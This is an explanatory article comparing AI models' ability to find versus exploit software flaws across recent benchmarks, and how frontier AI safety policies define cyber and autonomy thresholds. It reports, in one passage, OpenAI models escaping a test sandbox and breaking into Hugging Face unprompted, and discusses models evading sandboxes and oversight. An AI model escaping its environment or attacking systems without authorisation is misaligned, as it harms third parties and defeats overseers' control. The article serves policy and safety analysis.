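# The gap between finding and exploiting software flaws, and what it means for AI autonomy thresholds

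## What it means to find a flaw and to exploit it

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do what its security rules forbid. Building a working attack on a flaw, called an exploit, is a separate task from finding the flaw, and AI models became good at finding flaws before they could reliably exploit them. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, November 2026) measured both abilities on the same 100 tasks. The best AI system in the study recovered the target flaw in 88% of them and completed an exploit in 20%. The difference between two such rates is the find-exploit gap. It matters for safety policy because AI companies have promised stronger safeguards for models that reach certain levels of hacking ability, which they call capability thresholds.

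### From a suspicion to an attack

In security work, a weakness can count as a "vulnerability" even if nobody has exploited it. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen official definitions, and most require only that somebody could exploit or trigger the weakness.

An attack begins with a suspicion that some unusual input could make a piece of code misbehave. Many suspicions are wrong. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, points out that sorting real flaws from false alarms long remained a job for human experts.

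A trigger is an input that shows a flaw is real, often by crashing the program. Papers also call it a proof of concept or a proof of vulnerability. Testers can check a trigger mechanically. Wijayadi and colleagues ran each one against the flawed and repaired versions of a program, and accepted it only if the flawed version failed in the expected way and the repaired one did not.

The next stage is partial control, in which the attacker can choose something they should not be able to, such as which piece of memory the program reads out or what value it stores in a particular place. Specialists call a reusable ability of this kind a primitive. The exploit is complete only when the attacker uses primitives to achieve a result that the security rules forbid, such as running their own code or reading a protected file.

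An attacker first notices code that looks flawed, then confirms the flaw by triggering it, for example by making the program crash. The attacker next uses the flaw to gain some control over the program, and finally uses that control to achieve a goal such as stealing data.

Someone who crashes a program can perhaps do so again and keep other people from using it, which is sometimes a serious harm. But they have not read anything secret or run any code of their own. To do either, an attacker needs to control where and how the flaw corrupts the program's memory, which in a crash is largely accidental.

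For this reason, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes exploitation as a ladder and splits it into 16 abilities, each checked separately. Writing for the security firm Bugcrowd, Brumley says that defenders respond more urgently to higher rungs. A security team that receives an input that crashes a program will typically ask for a fix but give it low priority. Evidence that an attacker can read or write memory at will raises the priority, and a demonstration of full control usually brings advice to patch immediately.

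Some flaws can crash a program but can't be exploited, however skilled the attacker. In *ExploitGym*, a test that starts from known triggers, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) call a flaw "not yet an attack" and warn that their collection may contain flaws that nobody can exploit. They do not have a working exploit for every task, so an exploit rate well below 100% may reflect unexploitable flaws as well as the model's ability.

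### What defences change

Developers assume they will always miss some flaws, so they add defences, or mitigations, which make a flaw harder to exploit without removing it. One common defence changes where in memory a program keeps its code and data, so that an attacker cannot predict the locations. Another puts a secret value beside sensitive data and stops the program if that value changes. A sandbox isolates part of a program, so that an attacker who takes over that part cannot reach the rest of the computer. A hardened target is software, or a network, with modern defences switched on.

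One flaw is rarely enough to attack a hardened target. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, a report on a model made by their employer, Anthropic. A single flaw often allows only one forbidden action, such as reading protected memory or writing to it. An attacker who can write to memory but doesn't know where anything is stored gains little without another flaw that reveals the locations. The attacker must therefore find several flaws that work together, and the attack fails if any of them fails.

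Carlini and colleagues also distinguish defences that make an attack tedious from those that put a hard barrier in its way. They expect the first kind to protect less than it used to, because models running at large scale get through dull steps quickly, but they think hard barriers remain important.

### Zero-days and known flaws

A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers, according to Anthropic's account of its search for flaws in the Firefox browser with Mozilla, Firefox's developer. Because the maintainers do not know of the flaw, they have had no reason to write a fix. NIST's *zero day attack* entry also covers hardware and firmware.

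A known flaw, or n-day, is already public or patched, though some users may not have installed the fix. Lbath and colleagues cite research finding that a patch for software on company computers could take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines. Carlini and colleagues consider known flaws the more dangerous kind in some respects, because attackers can use the patch to locate the flaw.

Testers can measure what share of known flaws a model finds. Wijayadi and colleagues could report a recovery rate of 88% because they knew beforehand which flaw each program contained. In ordinary software, nobody knows how many flaws an agent has missed, so Lbath and colleagues judge systems on the share of reported flaws that prove real rather than the share of existing flaws that the systems find.

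A model may also have seen advisories, fixes and even finished exploits for known flaws in training, because these circulate publicly. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, warn that public tests make it hard to tell such exposure from skill on unseen flaws. Carlini and colleagues turned towards zero-days partly for this reason, since a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had yet found.

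### Agents, budgets and scores

The systems under test are agents, which are models that act in steps, using a tool, reading the result and choosing the next action based on it. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, prompts and limits. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent is a test of the harness and the model working together. Changing the harness can raise or lower a score. When Lee and Brumley added reminders mid-run, some models got further and one did much worse.

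Exploitation is a long-horizon task, meaning one that needs many dependent steps, so it matters when testers end a run. Lee and Brumley allowed 300 turns, where a turn is one round of model reasoning plus one tool call. They rejected a time limit because a slow service would count against the model, and a spending limit because prices differ so much between providers. Wang and colleagues set a two-hour limit. Lee and Brumley object that some models completed about eight times as many turns as others in that time.

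Agents also vary from one run to the next, so a score depends on how many attempts it allows. Single-attempt scoring, written pass@1, asks how often one try succeeds. Best-of-several scoring, pass@k, gives credit if at least one of *k* tries succeeds. A third measure, pass^k, gives credit only if all *k* succeed. If every try has the same chance *p* of success, and the tries are independent, then:

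- pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*
- pass^k = *p*^*k*

Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Over three tries, it has a 42% chance of succeeding every time. The pass@k formula gives it a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in those tries.

Testers do not know *p* and have to estimate it from a handful of runs. For an agent that succeeded in *C* of *N* attempts, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) estimates pass@k as the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain at least one success. That share is 1 − C(*N* − *C*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. An agent with one success in three runs scores 33% for one attempt, 67% for two and 100% for three. A large difference between pass@1 and pass@k shows that the model can produce solutions but does not do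 so consistently.

The right score depends on the use. An attacker who can practise in private needs only one success, so best-of-several scoring suits that case. Someone deciding whether to let a model work alone needs to know how often it succeeds on one try, and perhaps whether it succeeds every time. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a result for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which completed 61% of a set of retail-service tasks on one try but only 25% on all eight of eight tries. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, the model would have succeeded eight times in a row on only about 2% of them. The model was evidently reliable on some tasks and poor on others, which an average doesn't show.

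### Reliability, feedback and planning

Three explanations for the find-exploit gap are worth testing, and more than one of them may hold.

A model fails on reliability when it can do each part of the work but makes an error somewhere in the many dependent steps that exploitation requires. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps without a mistake about 61% of the time. At 95% per step, the figure falls to about 8%.

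A failed exploit attempt gives the agent too little feedback to know what to change. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) observes that a model can check a suspected memory flaw with almost no effort because a crash confirms it. Wang and colleagues, however, describe minimal feedback after a crash in the kernel, the core of an operating system.

In a planning failure, the agent chooses a poor route to the attack and does not revise it when the evidence suggests it won't work. Wijayadi and colleagues saw unsuccessful agents persist with theories that the program's behaviour had already contradicted.

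### Why the gap differs between tests

A find-exploit gap describes how a model performs in a particular test. The four tests below all measure whether an agent can turn a flaw into an attack, but they differ in almost every condition that could affect the result.

| Test | What the agent receives | Defences | What counts as an exploit | Attempts and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Firefox | Flaws the company had reported to Mozilla | Some removed, including the sandbox | Reading and writing a file on the target | Several hundred runs |
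| Lee and Brumley | Source code, a description and the patch | All standard defences on | Running the attacker's code, with lower rungs scored separately | Best of three runs, 300 turns each |
| Wang and colleagues | Source code, a description and a trigger | Off at first, then on for the successes | Capturing a secret by running unauthorised code through the intended flaw | One run, two hours |
| Wijayadi and colleagues | The flawed and repaired programs, without source code or a description | Standard hardening added in a follow-up | Capturing a secret through any flaw in the program | One run, nominally 1,000 model calls |

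A study can't compare finding with exploiting if it shows the agent where the flaw is. Wang and colleagues supply the trigger, so their main result is an exploit rate with no finding rate to compare it with. Wijayadi and colleagues make the agent find the flaw, but they also give it the repaired program, which is a strong hint. When they withheld that program, the finding and exploit rates both fell. Defences mainly affect the exploit rate, because an agent can still show that a flaw crashes a hardened target, but an attack that worked without a sandbox may achieve nothing inside one.

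How a test defines success can widen or remove the gap between finding and exploiting flaws, even when the model stays the same. Lee and Brumley criticise earlier tests for counting a crash as successful exploitation, which removes the distinction between triggering a flaw and exploiting it. Wang and colleagues are stricter and reject attacks that use a flaw other than the intended one. Under this rule, 90 of the 210 secrets that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured in their test did not count. Wijayadi and colleagues accept such attacks, so their 20% figure includes attacks on flaws other than those behind the 88% figure.

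## How AI companies' capability thresholds use the distinction

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety policy built around capability thresholds. A threshold is a level of ability that "would pose severe risk and require new robust mitigations", according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. OpenAI's thresholds for hacking depend on whether a model can exploit flaws as well as find them. Google DeepMind's depend on how much a model helps attackers, and Anthropic has no threshold for hacking.

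### What a threshold commits a developer to

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical level for each of three areas, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at High would significantly add to an existing route to severe harm, while a model at Critical could open a new one. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

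When a model reaches High, OpenAI promises to secure it during development and not to release it until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The framework doesn't list safeguards that would be good enough for Critical, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified some.

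OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. It chooses in advance which scores on automated tests will count as a warning, then runs the tests. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, reviews the results along with any other evidence and may ask for deeper testing by experts. It then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject.

The tests should use the best available harness and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because a determined attacker might get past the refusals. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since a better harness may later reveal more capability in the same model.

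As an exception to these promises, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model at High or Critical without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels for hacking

Under OpenAI's thresholds, a model reaches High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI says a model could do this by automating whole attacks on targets with reasonably good defences, or by automating the work of finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities, which roughly means those useful in a real attack. The vulnerabilities need not be zero-days, so a model could perhaps reach High with known flaws.

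A model reaches Critical if it meets either an exploit condition or an attack condition. The exploit condition requires a model that, given tools but no human help, can find unknown flaws of every severity and write working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The attack condition requires a model that, told only the broad goal, can plan a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish.

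| | Exploit condition | Attack condition |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | "identify", "zero-day" | No explicit requirement |
| Exploiting | "develop functional" exploits | "execute" |
| Breadth | "all severity levels", "many" systems | "end-to-end", meaning every stage of an attack |
| Defences | "hardened real-world" systems | "hardened targets" |
| Novelty | "zero-day" | "novel strategies" |
| Autonomy | "without human intervention" | "only a high level desired goal" |

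A model meets the exploit condition only if it can both find a flaw itself and exploit it. A perfect score in the tests by Lee and Brumley or by Wang and colleagues would not show this, because those tests describe the flaw to the agent. Nor would a perfect score in *CyberBinGym*, where the flaws are already known.

OpenAI does not define "many" or "hardened", and the threshold does not specify a success rate, budget or number of attempts, so deciding whether a model meets it takes a lot of judgement. For example, a model that exploits a particular system on 5% of its tries would score poorly on a single-attempt test. But if the tries were independent, an attacker who made 60 of them would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

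The attack condition requires more planning and seems to require less skill at finding flaws. OpenAI's explanation of the risk includes new ways of controlling compromised machines as well as new zero-days, so an attack could be novel even if every flaw it used were already public. The model would have to choose a route into the target, carry out each stage and adapt when something failed. It might be unable to do this even if it could write excellent exploits for web browsers.

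Both conditions limit human help, but OpenAI has described the limit in different ways. The company rated its model GPT-6 Astra as Critical in September 2026. In explaining that decision, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) paraphrases the exploit condition as finding and exploiting unknown flaws "without a person guiding each step". That is looser than "without human intervention", because a person who picks the target, sets up the tools and restarts failed runs has intervened without guiding each step.

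These definitions come from version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI had published the original in December 2023. Version 2 dropped the lower levels, "low" and "medium", because they had played no practical part in OpenAI's work. It also added that OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August 2026 that a revision was coming. By then, the company already suspected that Astra had reached Critical.

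### How Google DeepMind and Anthropic treat hacking

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) has a single level for hacking. A model reaches it by giving attackers "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to increase expected harm at a severe scale. Uplift means the help a model gives compared with a world without generative AI. The definition doesn't separate finding flaws from exploiting them, and it has no clause about human help. A model that only found flaws could in principle reach this level if skilled attackers could exploit them.

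Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) included a "cyber autonomy" level for models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations. A separate uplift level covered models that would let an amateur carry out sophisticated, severe attacks. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) kept the autonomy level but redefined it around a drastic fall in the cost of attacks, which full automation was one way to achieve. By version 3.1, only the uplift level remained.

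Google DeepMind's old autonomy level was in one respect much easier to reach than OpenAI's Critical level, because it concerned attacks on organisations with weak security. Google DeepMind reasoned that people with limited expertise could already attack these organisations, and that automation would make the attacks cheaper and allow many more of them. On that view, a model can do great damage without being able to exploit hardened software.

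Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The ability to exploit hardened software would not by itself cross any of these thresholds. Anthropic says it handles other concerns outside this policy, for instance in its rules for users, so it may still have safeguards against hacking.

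Anthropic has also changed what a threshold commits it to. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it could deploy a model if the model's abilities were well short of the thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

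The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, wrote in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints was better than promises a company would not keep, but it worried that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

### Two kinds of autonomy threshold

"Autonomy threshold" can mean the clause in a hacking threshold that limits human help, such as "without human intervention" in OpenAI's Critical level. It can also mean a separate threshold for doing long, varied work without supervision, whether or not the work involves hacking.

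Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had separate levels for cyber autonomy and general autonomy. The cyber level covered automated attacks. The general level described a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. A model could plausibly reach either level without the other, since a good automated hacker might be very bad at earning money or keeping a business account open.

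All three companies have since dropped or downgraded their thresholds for general autonomy. Google DeepMind had removed its threshold by version 2.0 of its framework. In October 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation" into a checkpoint, which would prompt more testing but not automatically require stricter safeguards. It had concluded that abilities at the level it first had in mind did not justify such safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI split its "Model Autonomy" category into AI self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation. It set High and Critical levels only for AI self-improvement, because it considered its accounts of how the other abilities might cause severe harm too immature.

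| Policy | Hacking | General autonomy | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High and Critical levels | Under study, without levels | High and Critical levels |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | One level, based on help to attackers | No level of its own, but a lower-tier level covers evading oversight | Two levels |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | None | One element of the threshold for misaligned systems | One threshold |

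The companies now put most weight on a model's ability to do AI research, because a model that speeds up AI development could bring other dangerous abilities sooner. OpenAI rates a model High if it helps researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It rates a model Critical if the model is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

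A model reaches one of Google DeepMind's capability levels when developers' use of it has substantially accelerated AI progress. It reaches another when it could do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost.

Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers for no more than five times the cost. It would also consider it met if AI progress doubled in speed, automation was plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend pointed to further acceleration. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year brought a ninefold improvement, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold improvement. The July 2026 revision clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools merely kept progress from slowing down.

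### Does exploitation show general autonomy?

One can argue from the companies' own definitions that the ability to exploit flaws is relevant to autonomy thresholds. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a sequence of actions long enough to cause the kind of harm its High levels describe, "without being directed by a human", and gives a cyberattack as an example. Exploitation is a long-horizon task in which the agent has to form a theory about how the program behaves, test it, and change course when the theory is wrong. Much other long work requires the same skills.

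The result of an exploitation test is also easy to check, because the agent either captures a secret that testers have hidden or it doesn't, and no one has to judge the quality of its work. Companies find AI research ability much harder to assess. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the AI research threshold then in force, and that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would like. Exploitation tests could provide more objective evidence of whether a model can sustain work on long tasks.

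Some evidence suggests that hacking ability and the ability to work alone rise together. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's models improved from 27% to 76% on a hacking exercise between August and November 2025, and the company linked its recent gains to models that could work alone for longer.

But the same report connects those longer runs with brute force, or trying a very large number of possibilities. This points to the main objection, which is that exploitation is a narrow skill with unusually clear success signals. An agent can find out within seconds that an attack has worked. Failed attempts on a private copy of the software have few consequences, so persistence can make up for poor judgement. Developers can also train models on large numbers of these tasks, because a program can mark the answers. A model that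 became good at exploitation through such training might be much worse at work where success takes months to show and people disagree about what counts as success.

General autonomy also includes abilities that an exploit test leaves out. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy includes deceiving people when an attack requires it. An exploit test also gives the agent its goal at the start, so it doesn't measure whether the agent can decide which questions are worth its time, as a research team must. OpenAI measures AI self-improvement with different tests from those it considers suitable for long-range autonomy.

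The objection applies less well to the middle of an attack, because the clear signal of a captured secret comes only at the end. Before then, feedback can be as sparse as in Wang and colleagues' kernel tasks. Success with so little feedback would be better evidence of general ability than a score on tasks that reward models at every step.

A model's success at exploiting software flaws is most useful as evidence against claims that the model is too limited to be dangerous. OpenAI lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims it could make to show that a misaligned model would be safe. Anthropic likewise expects early arguments that its models won't carry out sabotage to rely heavily on what the models cannot do. Exploiting a hardened target unaided seriously weakens a general claim that a model cannot sustain long, difficult work. It is weak evidence that the model could replace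 a company's researchers, and a developer would need tests of actual research to show that.

### Why exploiting flaws calls for different safeguards

If a model can only find flaws, attackers must write the exploits themselves, which takes rare skill when the software is hardened. The people most likely to misuse such a model are therefore those who already have that skill. The model's developer can watch for accounts that search other people's software for flaws at scale, and can keep newly found flaws confidential until the maintainers have fixed them.

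If the model can also write the exploit, its users no longer need that skill, and many more people could do harm with it. Refusals and access checks then matter much more. Protection against theft does too, because a thief who copies the model may be able to remove its safeguards. Companies disagree about how much protection is enough. Google DeepMind recommends defences against well-resourced criminals and insiders at its cyber level, but thinks stronger defences are probably not worth the harm to innovation, partly because automated defence would improve too.

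A model that can exploit flaws may also use that ability against its own developer. Developers test models inside sandboxes, and a model that can break out of a sandbox can get past one of the main safeguards. OpenAI's framework warns that a model capable of hacking and long-range autonomy could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. For that reason, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment before it widely uses a model rated High in cybersecurity inside the company, a requirement that a High rating in biology does not trigger.

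In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the isolated environment for an internal hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No one had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. A safeguard that only screened requests from outside users would not have helped, because no outside user was involved.

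OpenAI now plans separately for malicious users and for a model that takes unauthorised actions, and it applies the safeguards against unauthorised actions during development as well as after release. Google DeepMind's cyber level is narrower because it requires safeguards on use only when the model is released outside the company, although the separate level for evading oversight also covers risky internal uses.

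A model that finds flaws helps defenders fix their software before attackers notice the problem. If the model can also exploit those flaws, defenders can learn which ones are urgent and test whether a defence really stops an attack. Safeguards that block exploitation therefore hinder defenders too. OpenAI expected its checks on Astra to slow or stop some legitimate security work at first. It planned to give a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities, and then extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

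## Earlier tests on web applications and smart contracts

Exploiting a flaw is sometimes easier for an AI agent than finding it. In several tests on web applications and smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain), agents were fairly good at exploiting flaws that testers had described to them but bad at finding flaws themselves. Other results on the same kinds of software showed the opposite. Which task was harder depended on the target and on what the testers told the agent.

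### Known flaws with and without a description

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on 15 known flaws, most of them in web applications. The agent could browse the web, run commands, write files and read the public description of each flaw. A flaw counted as exploited if at least one of five tries succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%), and the other nine models exploited none.

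When the researchers withheld the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one flaw, or 7%. Fang and colleagues concluded that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it. Wijayadi and colleagues found the reverse in 2026.

But the same experiment also shows the usual gap between finding and exploiting. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 identified the correct flaw in 5 of the 15 cases but exploited only one of them. At the rate it exploited flaws that were described to it, it would have exploited about four. Five flaws are too few to be sure of the reason. GPT-4 may have had a vaguer idea of the flaw than a published description would have given it. It also planned poorly, typically choosing one type of attack and trying variations of it without going back to consider others.

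The kind of website mattered too. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, the best agent exploited 11 of 15 flaws (73%) without a description of them. Those flaws were on simple test websites, which presumably made them much easier to find.

### BountyBench

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) collected 40 flaws from 25 real software systems. Outside researchers had reported these flaws for rewards of $10 to $30,485. The study turned each flaw into three tasks, 120 in total, and gave eight agents up to three attempts at each.

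In the Detect task, the agent received the code, a running copy of the system and any logins it needed, but no description of the flaw. In the Exploit task, it also received the details of the flaw and the check that its attack had to pass. In the Patch task, it received the details and had to remove the flaw without breaking the software.

| Model and harness | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
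| OpenAI o3 in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| OpenAI o3 in the researchers' harness | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the researchers' harness | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |

Success rates across the eight agents ranged from 0% to 12.5% on Detect, from 32.5% to 67.5% on Exploit and from 35% to 90% on Patch. Every agent did better at Exploit than at Detect, so the gap again appeared to be reversed, with flaws harder to find than to exploit.

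However, Detect tested exploiting flaws as well as finding them. An agent got no credit for finding a flaw unless it submitted an attack that worked on the flawed version of the system and failed on a repaired one. The low Detect scores therefore reflect both difficulties, although the much higher Exploit scores suggest that finding the flaw was the harder part.

If o3 in Codex CLI exploited the flaws it found as often as it exploited flaws described to it, which was 47.5% of the time, its 12.5% score on Detect would mean that it found about 26% of the flaws. If it was worse at exploiting flaws it found itself, as GPT-4 was in 2024, it must have found more than 26%.

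Zhang and colleagues also gave agents increasing amounts of information about the flaw. They first named its general category, then added the title of the original report, and finally supplied the whole report. Agents did better as they received more. The eight agents together completed Detect tasks worth $9,700 in rewards with no information and $18,705 with only the category. Changing a line or two of a test's instructions can therefore make finding flaws look easy or hard.

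### Newer results on web applications

GPT-4, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are now old models, and their scores are useful mainly as history. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), another test of web applications, shows how quickly such results went out of date. It tested agents on 40 critical flaws, with and without a description. The paper gives the best result with a description as 13% in one place and 25% in another, both low. One agent did better without the descriptions because it searched for flaws itself and found easier ones.

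*CyberEvolver* (2026) lists published CVE-Bench scores over time. When models were given no description of the flaw, the best scores were 8% to 10% in March 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex reached 90% in February 2026. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the harnesses differed and a later audit found problems with the original scoring. But GPT-5.3-Codex also had no source code, so it had to find each flaw by probing the application from outside.

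OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 tasks in the same way for its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) and reported slightly better results than for earlier models. OpenAI's security experts consider the flaws relatively straightforward. Recent models can both find and exploit most flaws in this sort of target, so neither ability can be far ahead of the other.

### Finding and exploiting flaws in smart contracts

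A smart contract's code is usually public, and a flaw in it can let an attacker take money directly. Researchers can copy the blockchain into a private simulation, let an agent attack the copy, and measure exactly how much it steals.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, built SCONE-bench from 405 smart contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. The agent received the code and some financial details but no description of the flaw. It had 60 minutes to find a flaw and write an attack, which counted only if it left the agent with at least 0.1 more units of the blockchain's currency. The researchers counted the best of eight tries. The score does not separate finding from exploiting, so a failure could mean that the agent missed the flaw or that it found the flaw but could not exploit it.

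To reduce the chance that an attack had appeared in a model's training data, Xiao and colleagues looked separately at contracts exploited after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date when that data ends. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in that comparison, exploited 13 of 20 contracts.

Two models also searched 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both found two zero-days, which together yielded $3,694 in simulated funds. One pass over all the contracts with GPT-5 cost $3,476, leaving an average profit of about $109 per exploit. Most of the money was spent on contracts where the model found nothing it could exploit. When exploitable flaws are rare, searching for them can cost far more than writing the attacks, even if each attack is difficult.

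*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presented an updated test on 22 May 2026. The test used 12 exploits reported after 1 January 2026, the latest knowledge cutoff of any model in the comparison, and again allowed eight tries. Claude Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12 contracts. It extracted $35 million in simulated funds, about $15 million more than the next-best model.

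Simulated revenue doubled every 0.7 months (about three weeks) among Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5. For earlier models, Cheng and colleagues report a doubling time of 1.1 months, although the original SCONE-bench post gives 1.3. A doubling time of 0.7 months would multiply revenue by more than 100,000 in a year. That growth could not continue on a fixed set of contracts, because a model that has exploited all 12 can raise its score only by taking more money from each.

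Mythos Preview is no longer Anthropic's strongest hacking model. In a later system card, Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released.

### Why simulated revenue is an odd unit

Simulated revenue depends on how much money a contract holds as well as on the model's skill. In the original SCONE-bench results, two flaws accounted for 92% of the simulated revenue from contracts exploited after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Xiao and colleagues found almost no relationship between the complexity of a contract's code and the amount an attacker could take from it.

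A model that exploits one contract holding a lot of money can therefore outscore a model that exploits ten holding little. The growth rate has the same weakness, since exploiting one more large contract can look like a leap in ability. Cheng and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's lead largely to the fact that it exploited every contract, including one that no other model exploited.

Xiao and colleagues measured revenue because attackers care about money, and because a success rate ignores how fully a model uses a flaw. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, but a success rate would score them equally. Revenue is therefore useful for estimating economic harm, but the count of 12 contracts out of 12 is more informative than the $35 million for comparing finding with exploiting.

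### Results in both directions on smart contracts

EVMbench, a test that OpenAI built with the investment firm Paradigm, separately scores how well AI agents detect, patch and exploit flaws in smart contracts. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at exploiting flaws, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. Agents did worse at detecting flaws, and the best of them found 45.6%, according to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026).

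The exploit tasks covered only a selected subset of the flaws, so these scores are not directly comparable. An agent's exploit score rose from 65.2% to 95.7% when testers gave it hints, which is better evidence that finding the flaws was the obstacle.

Peng and colleagues suspected that models had seen many of the EVMbench flaws in training. They collected 22 real attacks from after mid-February 2026, too recent for any of their models to have learned about. The best agent detected 13 of the 20 flaws on which it was graded, or 65%. Five agents then each tried to exploit the flaws behind all 22 attacks, with six hours per attempt. None of the 110 attempts made a profit.

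On these incidents, agents were, as usual, much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. They spent most of their time reading code without settling on a plan, gave up after repeated failures, or could not put together the series of steps that a profitable attack required.

The zero is hard to reconcile with SCONE-bench, where Opus 4.5 exploited 65% of recent contracts despite being older than most of the models Peng and colleagues used for exploitation. The set-up probably explains part of the difference. SCONE-bench gave the agent useful financial details and a large starting balance, while Peng and colleagues made agents gather more of the information and arrange the necessary funds themselves. Their models also predate Mythos Preview. Zhou works for BlockSec, a blockchain security firm where Peng did the work as an intern, so both had a professional interest in whether AI can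 replace human auditors.

The tests also measure finding differently. Peng and colleagues gave credit for naming the right flaw in a written report and did not penalise false alarms, while BountyBench required a working attack. The same agent would therefore score higher at finding flaws on the first test than on the second.

### What the easier targets have in common

Exploit rates may be high because many attacks on these targets are short. In the 2024 study by Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 averaged about 11 to 49 actions, depending on the flaw, and some of those were just navigating a website. Many of the flaws are also permission errors. One in BountyBench let a user delete someone else's project. Deleting the project both triggers and exploits the flaw, so the agent doesn't have to turn a crash into control of the program's memory.

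Agents also get an immediate, exact signal when an exploit succeeds, because the attacker's balance rises. OpenAI gives this as the reason agents do best at exploiting in EVMbench, where "the objective is explicit" and they can keep trying until they have drained the funds. An agent looking for flaws gets no such signal when it has found them all, and some agents stopped after finding one.

But Peng and colleagues' incidents had an equally exact signal of success, and the agents exploited none of them. The length of the attack and the feedback along the way may therefore matter more than a clear signal at the end.

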